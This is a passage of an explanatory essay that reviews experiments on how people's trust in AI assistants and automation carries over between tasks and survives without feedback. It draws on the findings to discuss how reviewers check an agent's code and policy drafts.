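A wrong starting belief matters less if people correct it quickly. To work out how quickly they should, Biswas and colleagues asked participants in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. They used the replies to calculate n, the number of earlier answers each person's starting belief was worth. Under Bayes' rule, a belief m should then move by (f − m)/(n + t) after answer number t, where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

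For example, suppose someone starts with a belief of 70% that is worth nine earlier answers. Under Bayes' rule, one right answer should raise it by 3 points and one wrong answer should lower it by 7. The participants moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far. If two people held beliefs of this weight, started 10 points apart and saw the same ten answers, Bayes' rule would leave them about 5 points apart, while the participants' slower updating would leave them about 7 apart. Noise in the estimates of n may explain some of the slowness, since fewer than half of the trials passed the strictest consistency checks, but looser checks gave nearly the same result.

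When trust was 10 points higher, the odds of letting the assistant answer were about 20% higher. But trust carried over from an earlier task has only a small effect on delegation. Ten extra points at the end of one task become 3 at the start of the next, which raises the odds by about 6%. Someone who would otherwise have delegated half the time would do so 51% of the time.

People also delegated more when they were less confident in their own ability. When they were equally confident in the assistant, a 30-point drop in self-confidence was associated with nearly 60% higher odds of delegating. A reviewer who knows Python well but consumer law poorly might therefore rely on her agent much more for the refund policy than for code, without trusting it any more. Such differences in self-confidence could easily affect delegation more than trust carried over from another task.

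### When carry-over is rational

Biswas and colleagues treat zero carry-over as the rational benchmark because they consider the tasks unrelated. By this standard, a person should ignore how well the assistant did at grammar when deciding how much to trust it about pictures. But this is right only if an AI's accuracy at one task doesn't help predict its accuracy at another, and it often does.

Suppose a reviewer's agent runs on one of two models, and she doesn't know which. The stronger model gets 90% of code changes right and sorts 70% of emails correctly. The weaker model gets 60% right on both tasks. She thinks the two models are equally likely, so before seeing any work she should expect the agent to sort 65% of emails correctly. She then checks ten code changes.

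- If nine are right, the odds are nearly 10 to 1 that she has the stronger model. She should now expect 87% on code and 69% on emails.
- If six are right, the odds are about 22 to 1 that she has the weaker one. She should expect 61% on code and 60% on emails.

A 26-point difference in her beliefs about code justifies a difference of about 9 points in her beliefs about emails, before she has read any emails. Under the zero benchmark, all of this one-third carry-over would count as a mistake.

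More generally, let μ be the average accuracy of agents at a task, s the spread of their accuracies, and ρ the correlation between accuracy on code and on emails from one agent to another. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, then:

expected accuracy on emails = μ(emails) + ρ × s(emails)/s(code) × (estimated accuracy on code − μ(code))

With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.3, the right carry-over is 0.3, about what the main regression found. So the experiment can't show that people carry over too much unless we know the correlation, which the participants could not have known. Carry-over did mislead them, because anyone who had just seen 90% on pictures had only the 30% and 60% tasks to choose from, but they could not have predicted that.

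Under the formula, a good record on code is a reason to expect the agent to do better on emails than agents usually do, but not to expect the same success rate as on code. A reviewer also needs to know roughly how well agents usually sort emails. If she doesn't, she may fall back on the figure she knows from code.

There is some evidence that people generalize too much from an AI's performance on one task to its performance on others. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to estimate how well either an AI or another person had answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. The AI's actual performance was about as correlated across topics as the other person's, but participants expected the AI's to be much more correlated, even when they saw its real scores after each set of questions. In the group with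 a low-scoring AI, average estimates fell by a similar amount in all four topics after the first round, although participants had initially underrated it at maths and video games. The study used language models from before 2023, but the error lies in people's assumptions about AI, and it isn't obvious that newer models would remove it.

The harm from partial carry-over depends on what else the reviewer knows. In the invented example, 25% of the drafts are flawed, and the reviewer learned on code to expect 5%. If she would otherwise estimate the rate correctly but gives the rate from code a weight of 30%, she expects 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19% of the drafts to be flawed. Her loss per 100 drafts is then 59, compared with 57 for the best rule and 102 for the rule from code. Carry-over of the size measured so far is therefore nearly harmless to reviewers who have a sound independent estimate of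 how many drafts are flawed. The concern is about reviewers who have no such estimate.

### Similar tasks, and which task seems harder

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, first presented in 2018, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested with 32 people whether the carry-over of trust between two tasks depends on how closely the tasks are related. The tasks were for either a household robot, which fetched objects or found its way around a room, or a simulated self-driving car, which parked or dealt with junctions and other traffic. Participants rated how much they trusted the machine with three tasks on a seven-point scale, watched it succeed or fail twice at related tasks, and then rated the original three again.

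Trust carried over more between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in another task of the same type, and by 1.78 points from their trust in a task of a different type. Trust in the different type still changed slightly. Soh and colleagues modelled trust as Bayesian learning in which evidence from one task affects trust in another more when the two are similar. This model predicted people's ratings better than earlier models that used a single trust score for all tasks. A rational learner of this kind would carry some trust over between nearly all tasks, but very little between very different ones.

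Trust gained from a success also carried over more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. In the driving tests, people who had watched the car succeed at something hard trusted it almost as much with something easier, with a gap of 1.25 points. When they had watched it succeed at something easy, they trusted it 2.43 points less with something harder. The household tasks showed the same pattern, although the paper's text appears to have swapped the two averages. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

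Most people who can't program would say code is harder than policy, and most programmers would probably say sorting emails is easier than either. If trust carries over from harder tasks to easier ones, as this pattern suggests, a reviewer who has watched an agent repair a checkout page will readily trust it with customer emails. A programmer who regards a refund policy as "just writing" will also trust the agent with that, but one who regards consumer law as difficult may not. Two reviewers with the same experience could therefore begin with quite different levels of trust in the agent's policy work.

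Tasks that are hard for people needn't be hard for an AI, so human difficulty can be a poor guide to what an AI can do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports an experiment in which 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve problems from an international school maths test. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They raised their expectations most after it solved a hard problem and lowered them most after it failed an easy one. The version they were judging, ChatGPT 3.5, was right 82% of the time, and its accuracy was not correlated with how hard the problems were for people.

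Dreyfuss and Raux also let people learn from experience. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to the AI, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. People did better than the AI on easy problems (78% to 66%) but worse on hard ones (23% to 66%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box". A company that gives one friendly, named agent both the code and the customer emails might be encouraging its reviewers to treat the two jobs alike.

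A newer experiment casts some doubt on the importance of task difficulty. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a diagram that would earn them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be chance. However, participants were bidding to use the tool on another diagram, so the experiment did not test whether trust carries over to a different kind of work. The evidence that trust carries over from hard tasks to easy ones still comes mainly from robot experiments with a few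 dozen people and from the maths problems.

### From one answer to the next

Reviewers often judge an agent by a few striking cases. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a single case. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

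People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers had to search for pairs where they did. The researchers estimated that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs in 46% of random pairs, compared with 32% for a right answer.

That is a reason to expect little carry-over from code to policy, since the two look about as unrelated as many of these pairs. Beliefs did carry over between the tasks in Biswas and colleagues' study, which also look unrelated, but their participants saw ten answers from one assistant rather than one answer from an unnamed model. A reviewer has seen her agent do hundreds of things, so if small inferences add up, she is more like the participants who saw ten answers.

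Vafa and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can perform worse in practice, because people choose which tasks to give it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A better one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users conclude that the second model is good at maths in general and give it all three subjects. If they ask about each equally often, it is wrong a third of the time.

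To test this, they scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched what the models could do. The models date from 2023 or shortly before and have long been superseded. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). When the scoring was set for a user who relies on a model only if she is at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

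The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. The margins are small, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers. At the 99% setting, the score also depends almost entirely on people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. A user could be more likely to be surprised by each of its errors and still suffer less harm from them in total.

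The arithmetic example still holds despite these objections, and it describes the move from code to policy rather well. A company hands its refund policy to an agent because the agent is good at code, so the better the agent gets at testable work, the more untestable work people are likely to give it.

### Distrust carries over too

A carry-over of 0.3 applies to low trust as much as to high trust. A reviewer who reads her agent's code before the tests run sees many failures, and may then trust the customer emails less than they deserve.

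Distrust may even spread from one system to another. In *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people who learned of a failure by a government AI system generalised it more broadly than a failure by a human official. Their favoured explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than they see other people. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether distrust spreads among unrelated forecasting and sorting algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use the others. However, operators of automated machinery have sometimes distrusted only the function that failed.

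This could help a company whose reviewers are otherwise too trusting, as Vafa and colleagues' finding that wrong answers count for more also suggests. But general suspicion only lowers a reviewer's threshold for flagging something, and doesn't help her tell the kettle email from the rest.

### Ten trials with the answers shown

Nearly all of these participants were members of the public, recruited online and paid a few dollars for a short session. A reviewer with a year of experience has far more evidence about her agent's code than they had about theirs. If she follows the formula for emails, she should give that evidence more weight than ten trials. She may also know more about where agents fail, but knowledge of AI does not guarantee caution. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who scored higher on AI literacy initially expected slightly more of the assistant.

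Biswas and colleagues had participants choose between their own answer and the assistant's before seeing what the assistant would say, so the participants weren't reviewing, either. A reviewer already has the draft and must decide how closely to read it, and Pyae's survey found no detectable link between trusting an AI and double-checking it. Trust that carries over might change which tasks a reviewer gives the agent without much changing how she checks its work.

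The most important difference is that Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every trial, in every task. This gave them ten chances to correct their starting beliefs, which they did at about half speed. A reviewer of refund policies may get no corrections, in which case even a small carry-over could last as long as she does the job.

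## Experiments on judging an AI with and without the right answers

Whether a reviewer can manage without corrections depends on three separate things: whether people learn how far to trust an AI while they still see the right answers, whether they keep what they learned after the answers stop, and whether they apply it to a new kind of task. A reviewer who moves from code to policy needs all three, because she loses the answers and changes tasks at the same time.

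### Five conversations with an adviser

In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people who were given the right answers with people who weren't. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

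The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether it was right or wrong. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of those four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

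| Experiment | Fifth question | Right answers shown? | Adviser never right before | Right half the time | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students | Participant unsure | Yes | 61% | 80% | 95% |
| 2: 128 students | Participant unsure | No | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| 3: 106 students | Participant sure and right | Yes | 21% | – | 67% |
| 3: 97 students | Participant sure and right | No | 48% | – | 38% |
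| 4: 140 adults, AI adviser | Participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | – | 55% | 90% |
| 4: 123 adults, human adviser | Participant sure, right or wrong | Yes | – | 45% | 51% |

In Experiment 1, participants learned from the adviser's record, but far too little. Given how unsure they were about the fifth question, about 40% would have switched answers by chance, yet 61% switched when the adviser had been wrong on all four previous questions. In Experiment 2, where participants didn't have the right answers, the adviser's record made no difference.

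Those two experiments took place at different times with different students, so Experiment 3 assigned 420 students at random to see the right answers or not. It also used a harder test, in which the adviser always argued for the wrong answer on a fifth question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right (48% to 38%). That gap could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advisers, but there is no sign that they learned to avoid them.

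The other students in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. Hints persuaded fewer people, but those who saw the right answers still followed hints from a reliable source more often (25% vs. 6%). People may therefore just learn how often a source is right, without needing rapport with it.

In Experiment 3, 67% of participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one after feedback had confirmed the adviser's perfect record. Only 38% did so when the adviser had the same record without feedback confirming it. Feedback had taught participants that the adviser was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. A reviewer whose agent's code has passed its tests for a year may also be easier to mislead when she reads the agent's policy draft, although in the experiment the fifth question was the same kind of task as the first four.

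Experiment 4 compared an AI adviser, now running on GPT-5, with human advisers. Of the 386 participants, 263 made decisions and the rest acted as advisers. Across all five conversations, the decision-makers ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. A perfect record greatly increased agreement with the AI but made no significant difference for human advisers. This doesn't show that reviewers would trust an agent over an expert colleague, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer. About half the time, it was not the answer they had chosen themselves. Some had the right answer but explained it badly.

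### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4, participants switched to the AI's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. After it had been right four times, they switched in 90%, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see evidence of errors. They may slightly understate how much trust can grow, because more of the AI's answers were true in those first conversations than in the fifth. A fairer comparison, which they ran afterwards, found a rise from 74% to 90%. The evidence that trust falls is more consistent. In Experiment 1, agreement with the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, whereas in Experiment 2, without feedback, there was no clear change.

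If trust starts high, a reviewer can overtrust an agent's policy drafts without having seen its code. A colleague from customer service who has never used the agent may trust it just as much. Experience with code could make a reviewer more cautious than that colleague if she has seen the agent fail. If she has seen only code that passed its tests, she has had little reason to lower her trust and, judging by the 67%, may even have raised it.

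Participants without feedback noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Yet in the fifth conversation, they trusted it as much as people whose adviser had been right every time. A policy reviewer might likewise strike out a clause she knows is illegal and then read the next one no more carefully.

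Participants were also better at telling true arguments from false ones when they were confident in their own answers. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that participants who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. Among those who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. A liking for effortful thinking modestly predicted how well participants resisted the adviser, but self-reported knowledge of the subject did not.

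Some earlier experiments had more hopeful results. As Jones and colleagues recount, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants estimated the dates of historical events, and could easily have dismissed an adviser who dated the signing of the US constitution to 1450. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works well for people who are usually right. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by choosing questions so that each participant had got about half of them wrong. A reviewer who knows consumer law well might therefore learn something about an agent from how often it agrees with her, but the same method will lead a reviewer who knows little to trust an agent that shares her mistakes.

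The experiments were short, offered no reward for accuracy and used an adviser that was often misleading by design. They tested learning only while participants were receiving feedback. The groups without feedback never had any, so they resemble someone whose first job is reviewing policy more than someone who reviewed code before moving to policy.

### Learning which answers to doubt

A good reviewer needs to know which pieces of her agent's work to doubt, as well as how often it is right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn when to doubt an AI from its stated confidence. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so only the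 AI's confidence could help them.

With an ordinary AI, which was more often right when it was more confident, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. It rose about as much when the AI was systematically overconfident (55% to 87%) or underconfident (62% to 88%). With the ordinary AI, participants' hit and false-alarm rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.6 to about 2.2, so they became better at telling when the AI was right, not just more trusting or more suspicious overall.

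Li and Steyvers model the learning with a simple equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's belief that it is right, then:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight the participant gives to the AI's stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to how wrong v was. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. Participants believed the AI when its stated confidence was above the level at which v equals 50%. This cut-off rose from roughly 25% to near 66%, not far from the best value of about 75%.

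A confidence cut-off learned with one AI could lead people to accept many wrong answers from another. By the same calculation, participants with the underconfident AI learned to believe it whenever its stated confidence was above about 29%. If they had applied that rule strictly to the overconfident AI, they would have accepted about 96% of its wrong answers. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent that expresses low confidence in good code and high confidence in bad policy. Li and Steyvers never switched participants from one AI to another, and they list transfer and absent feedback among their open questions.

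They did test an AI that was more often right when it was less confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of this group never did much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Even though they saw the right answer after every trial, participants struggled to stop assuming that a confident AI was more likely to be right. A policy reviewer would have to unlearn the same assumption without seeing the right answers.

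### Feedback that changes nothing

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their three-task experiment, in which participants had corrected their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Participants left 67.3% of the 7,200 ratings unchanged after seeing whether the AI was right. Among the ratings they did change, the average correction was 95% of the Bayesian amount.

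The slow average correction came mostly from many ratings that didn't change and a few that changed a lot. The 95% figure probably overstates how well participants learned, since it leaves out the times they should have changed their rating but didn't. Someone who took the answer into account might still leave their rating unchanged. If a participant is 90% sure of the AI and her belief carries the weight of nine earlier answers, one more right answer should raise it by only one point, and few people would bother to report that. Biswas and colleagues can't distinguish such rounding from a real failure to learn.

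Some of it appears to have been a real failure. People who changed at least one rating started a task about 31 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average and ended it 21 points away. People who never changed a rating had seen equally surprising results, but they started and finished about 30 points away.

Professional knowledge doesn't reliably solve this problem. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. algorithms* (2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

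A company that asks its reviewers how much they trust an agent may therefore learn little about how they review its work. People's stated beliefs can stay the same as evidence accumulates, or change without affecting their behaviour. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 2, participants without feedback correctly said that the adviser with a perfect record had made fewer errors, but they followed the worst adviser just as often.

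### After the answers stop

The closest laboratory match to leaving testable code is an experiment that gives people the right answers and later takes them away. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports one with 300 novices, who judged how likely it was that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. The experiment had three phases:

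1. For 100 pictures, participants saw the right answer after each judgement.
2. For another 100, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement. The AI was right about 94% of the time.
3. For the last 180, they saw neither, and better judgements gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

All participants saw predictions from the same AI, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were less confident than its accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

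The researchers measured calibration separately from the ability to tell the cells apart. Calibration here means the match between participants' stated probabilities and the facts about the cells, and has nothing to do with their beliefs about the AI. The researchers sorted each person's judgements into five bands, from low to high probability. For band k, let n be the number of judgements, p the average stated probability and f the share of cells that really were blasts. With N judgements in all, half of them about blasts:

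- calibration error = Σ (n/N)(p − f)², which is 0 for perfect calibration;
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(f − 0.5)², which is 0 for someone who can't tell the cells apart and 0.25 for someone who always can.

For example, if someone gives each cell in a set a 95% chance of being a blast and 70% of them are blasts, the calibration error in that band is 0.0625. The average error in every group was about that large during the first phase. By the last phase, it had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, which is like going from 25 points off every time to 20 points off. It hardly changed in the other two groups.

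Resolution, which measures how well participants told the cells apart, rose slightly in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, but not reliably more than in the other groups. The share of cells on the correct side of 50% rose by about three percentage points in every group, from roughly 69%. The estimates of participants who had seen the cautious AI became less extreme in general, but the researchers found no sign that these participants had learned which cells deserved more caution.

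Nobody's accuracy collapsed when the right answers stopped, which is mildly encouraging evidence that people keep what they have learned. But every group saw the AI's predictions in the middle phase, and these were nearly as informative as the right answers. The experiment therefore can't show how well people keep what they learned from right answers alone. The median session also lasted only 48 minutes, so the results are little evidence of how a reviewer would perform in a second month of working on policy.

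The unchanged groups were as overconfident after 100 right answers and 100 highly accurate predictions as they were before. A reviewer could likewise get good feedback on code for a long time and still be too sure of her judgements, as many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were. If she mainly carries over a general level of certainty, it will suit policy drafts only if she judges them about as well as she judges code.

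### A better score or a different threshold

In a second experiment that withdrew feedback, students who had received it during training seemed to diagnose better. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) trained medical students on simulated cases with help from an AI and then tested them without it. Some students were told after every training case whether they and the AI were right. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, reanalysed the results for the 221 students who had AI help. On 30 test cases that depended on a sign nobody had told them about, students who had received feedback got 56% right. Students who had seen only the AI's advice got 48%, and those who had also seen its confidence got 46%.

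However, the correct diagnosis in all 30 cases was "positive", so students could have done better by learning to recognise the hidden sign or just by saying "positive" more often. On the 40 cases with familiar signs, the students with feedback got 74% right, compared with 78% and 80% for the other two groups. Overall, all three groups got 65% to 66% right. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore consider it possible that feedback shifted the students' threshold for saying "positive" without making them better at telling cases apart. Cabitza and Vicente also assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is not quite random.

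Scores for how well people rely on an AI can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of breaking an AI's advice into parts and adding explanations. The share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. It rose because people followed the AI more often, and they did not get detectably better at catching its errors. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, participants would have scored 75% by following it blindly. A company that used such scores on code to choose its policy reviewers could end up picking the people who trust the AI most.

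People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, had 86 medical students classify simulated cases, some with an AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one type of difficult case. Once the AI was gone, the students who had used it still got 26% of those cases wrong, compared with 1% for students who had worked alone. They also extended the mistake to new, ambiguous cases, choosing the AI's category 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group. If a support agent keeps filing overheating kettles under general enquiries, its reviewer may come to believe they belong there, and still believe it after the company replaces the agent.

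### When the task itself is a matter of opinion

Policy drafting lacks feedback partly because people disagree about what a good policy is. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) examines whether such subjectivity affects trust. In this study, "feedback" means the user correcting the system, the reverse of the kind discussed so far.

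In one experiment, 107 people checked a system that marked human faces in photographs. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, but participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the last. In two other experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. It was also right 80% of the time throughout, but participants' estimates rose, even among those who made no corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is an obvious error, while the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so users may gradually come to agree with the system's choices.

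If that is right, a reviewer's trust in an agent's policy drafts could grow even if the drafts didn't improve. But the comparison is weak, because the two tasks differed in so many ways that subjectivity may not explain the result. The passages had right answers, and participants could usually tell when the system was wrong. The text system also gave reasons, which the face system didn't.

These participants did only one of the tasks, so the experiments don't show what someone who had learned to distrust the face system would have made of the text system. Few of the designs in this section go beyond learning with the answers at hand:

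| Experiment | Learning while answers arrive | Keeping it after they stop | Applying it to a new kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Li and Steyvers | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Data in *The Belief Update Gate* | Tested | Not tested | Tested, but the answers kept arriving |
| *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* | Tested | Tested within one session | Not tested |
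| Data reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Tested | Tested on new cases of the same task | Not tested |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Not tested, as nobody supplied answers | Not tested | Not tested, as each person did one task |

None of these experiments both stops giving people the right answers and moves them to a different task. Even one that did would not match the situation of the reviewer at the online shop, who checks code in the morning and policy in the afternoon, because she still gets feedback on the code. Seeing tests fail might remind her that the agent makes mistakes, or seeing them pass might renew a trust that nothing in the afternoon will correct.

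## Experiments on training operators with automation failures

Reviewers who see tests fail might check later work more carefully. Industrial psychologists have tested a similar idea by letting some operators of simulated aircraft and process plants see the automation fail, then measuring how well those operators checked it later. None of the automation was a language model, but several experiments recorded which instruments operators looked at and which faults they missed, so their results are better evidence about checking than trust ratings are.

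### Steady automation and divided attention

The classic experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

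After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some of the constant-reliability automation was consistently poor, so a steady record may be enough to make people complacent, even when it is a poor one. A coding agent that passes its tests at about the same rate every week has a steady record of this kind.

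When people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught them very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently recognise the failures, but had missed them when they were attending to other tasks. A reviewer who checks 200 emails while two other agents wait for her approval may therefore miss more errors than a reviewer who is only checking emails, whatever either of them learned from reviewing code.

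In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that is true of all training, neither a year of reviewing code nor a course on reviewing policy would help much. But Manzey had helped run several experiments in Berlin in which one kind of training did help.

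### A spacecraft with an unreliable alarm

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks that competed for their attention.

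On the first day, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On the second, they practised on ten faults with the aid, after the researchers had warned everyone that it could fail. It worked throughout for about half of the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the rest. To make sure that these students noticed the missing alarms, the experimenter had them write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done.

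The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, and handled the other 11 correctly.

| Behaviour in the test | Warning only | Warning and two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute to see readings before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
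| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the system more when nothing seemed wrong, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault without an alarm. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11. The groups were small, so the 95% intervals are wide (about 44% to 97% and about 2% to 52%), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

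The other group soon caught up. After one missed alarm in the test, only about one in five overlooked the next, so they learned roughly as much from a single failure in the test as the others had from two in training. This was probably because an unrepaired fault pushed the readings so far out of range that it was hard to ignore. The reviewer at the online shop would get no such signal after overlooking the email about the overheating kettle.

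Missed alarms in training made no measurable difference to how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Students who eventually rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings earlier in the test, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But students who checked diagnoses more thoroughly were not detectably more watchful while the alarm was silent, and those who made commission errors were no more likely to make omission errors. In this simulation, at least, carefulness does not seem to be a single trait.

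That conclusion is tentative because 23 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If training had reduced the share who followed the wrong diagnosis from 80% to 50%, a study this small would probably not have detected it.

An earlier experiment had similar results. As Bahner and colleagues recount, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) gave people wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but an exploratory analysis found that they didn't check more while the alarm was silent. In both experiments, people improved their checking only of the function that had failed, although the same aid performed both functions.

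The students may have concluded that the aid was unreliable in general, but they didn't check everything it did. The result fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, because looking for trouble when there is no alarm and testing a diagnosis after one sounds happen at different times and require different steps.

### Why distrust sometimes spreads

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had found a different result with another simulated plant. Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted another of its functions less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. They also watched automation more closely when they trusted it less. The Berlin aid's alarm and diagnosis were two functions of the same aid, so students who had experienced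 missed alarms should have trusted its diagnoses less and checked them more.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Muir and Moray based their conclusion that distrust spreads on operators' ratings of their own trust, while the Berlin team counted mouse clicks. The Berlin students may well have trusted the whole aid less and still changed only the check they had learned to make from its failures. Pyae's survey of chatbot users also suggests that people's trust in a system doesn't always predict how much they check it.

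How a system presents itself may matter too. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home. In each round, students could adjust the lights themselves or leave a room to a voice assistant. The automation worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. Over the next 48, it failed 40% of the time in the living room but never in the other rooms. Half of the students used one assistant for the whole house, and the other half used a separate named voice for each room.

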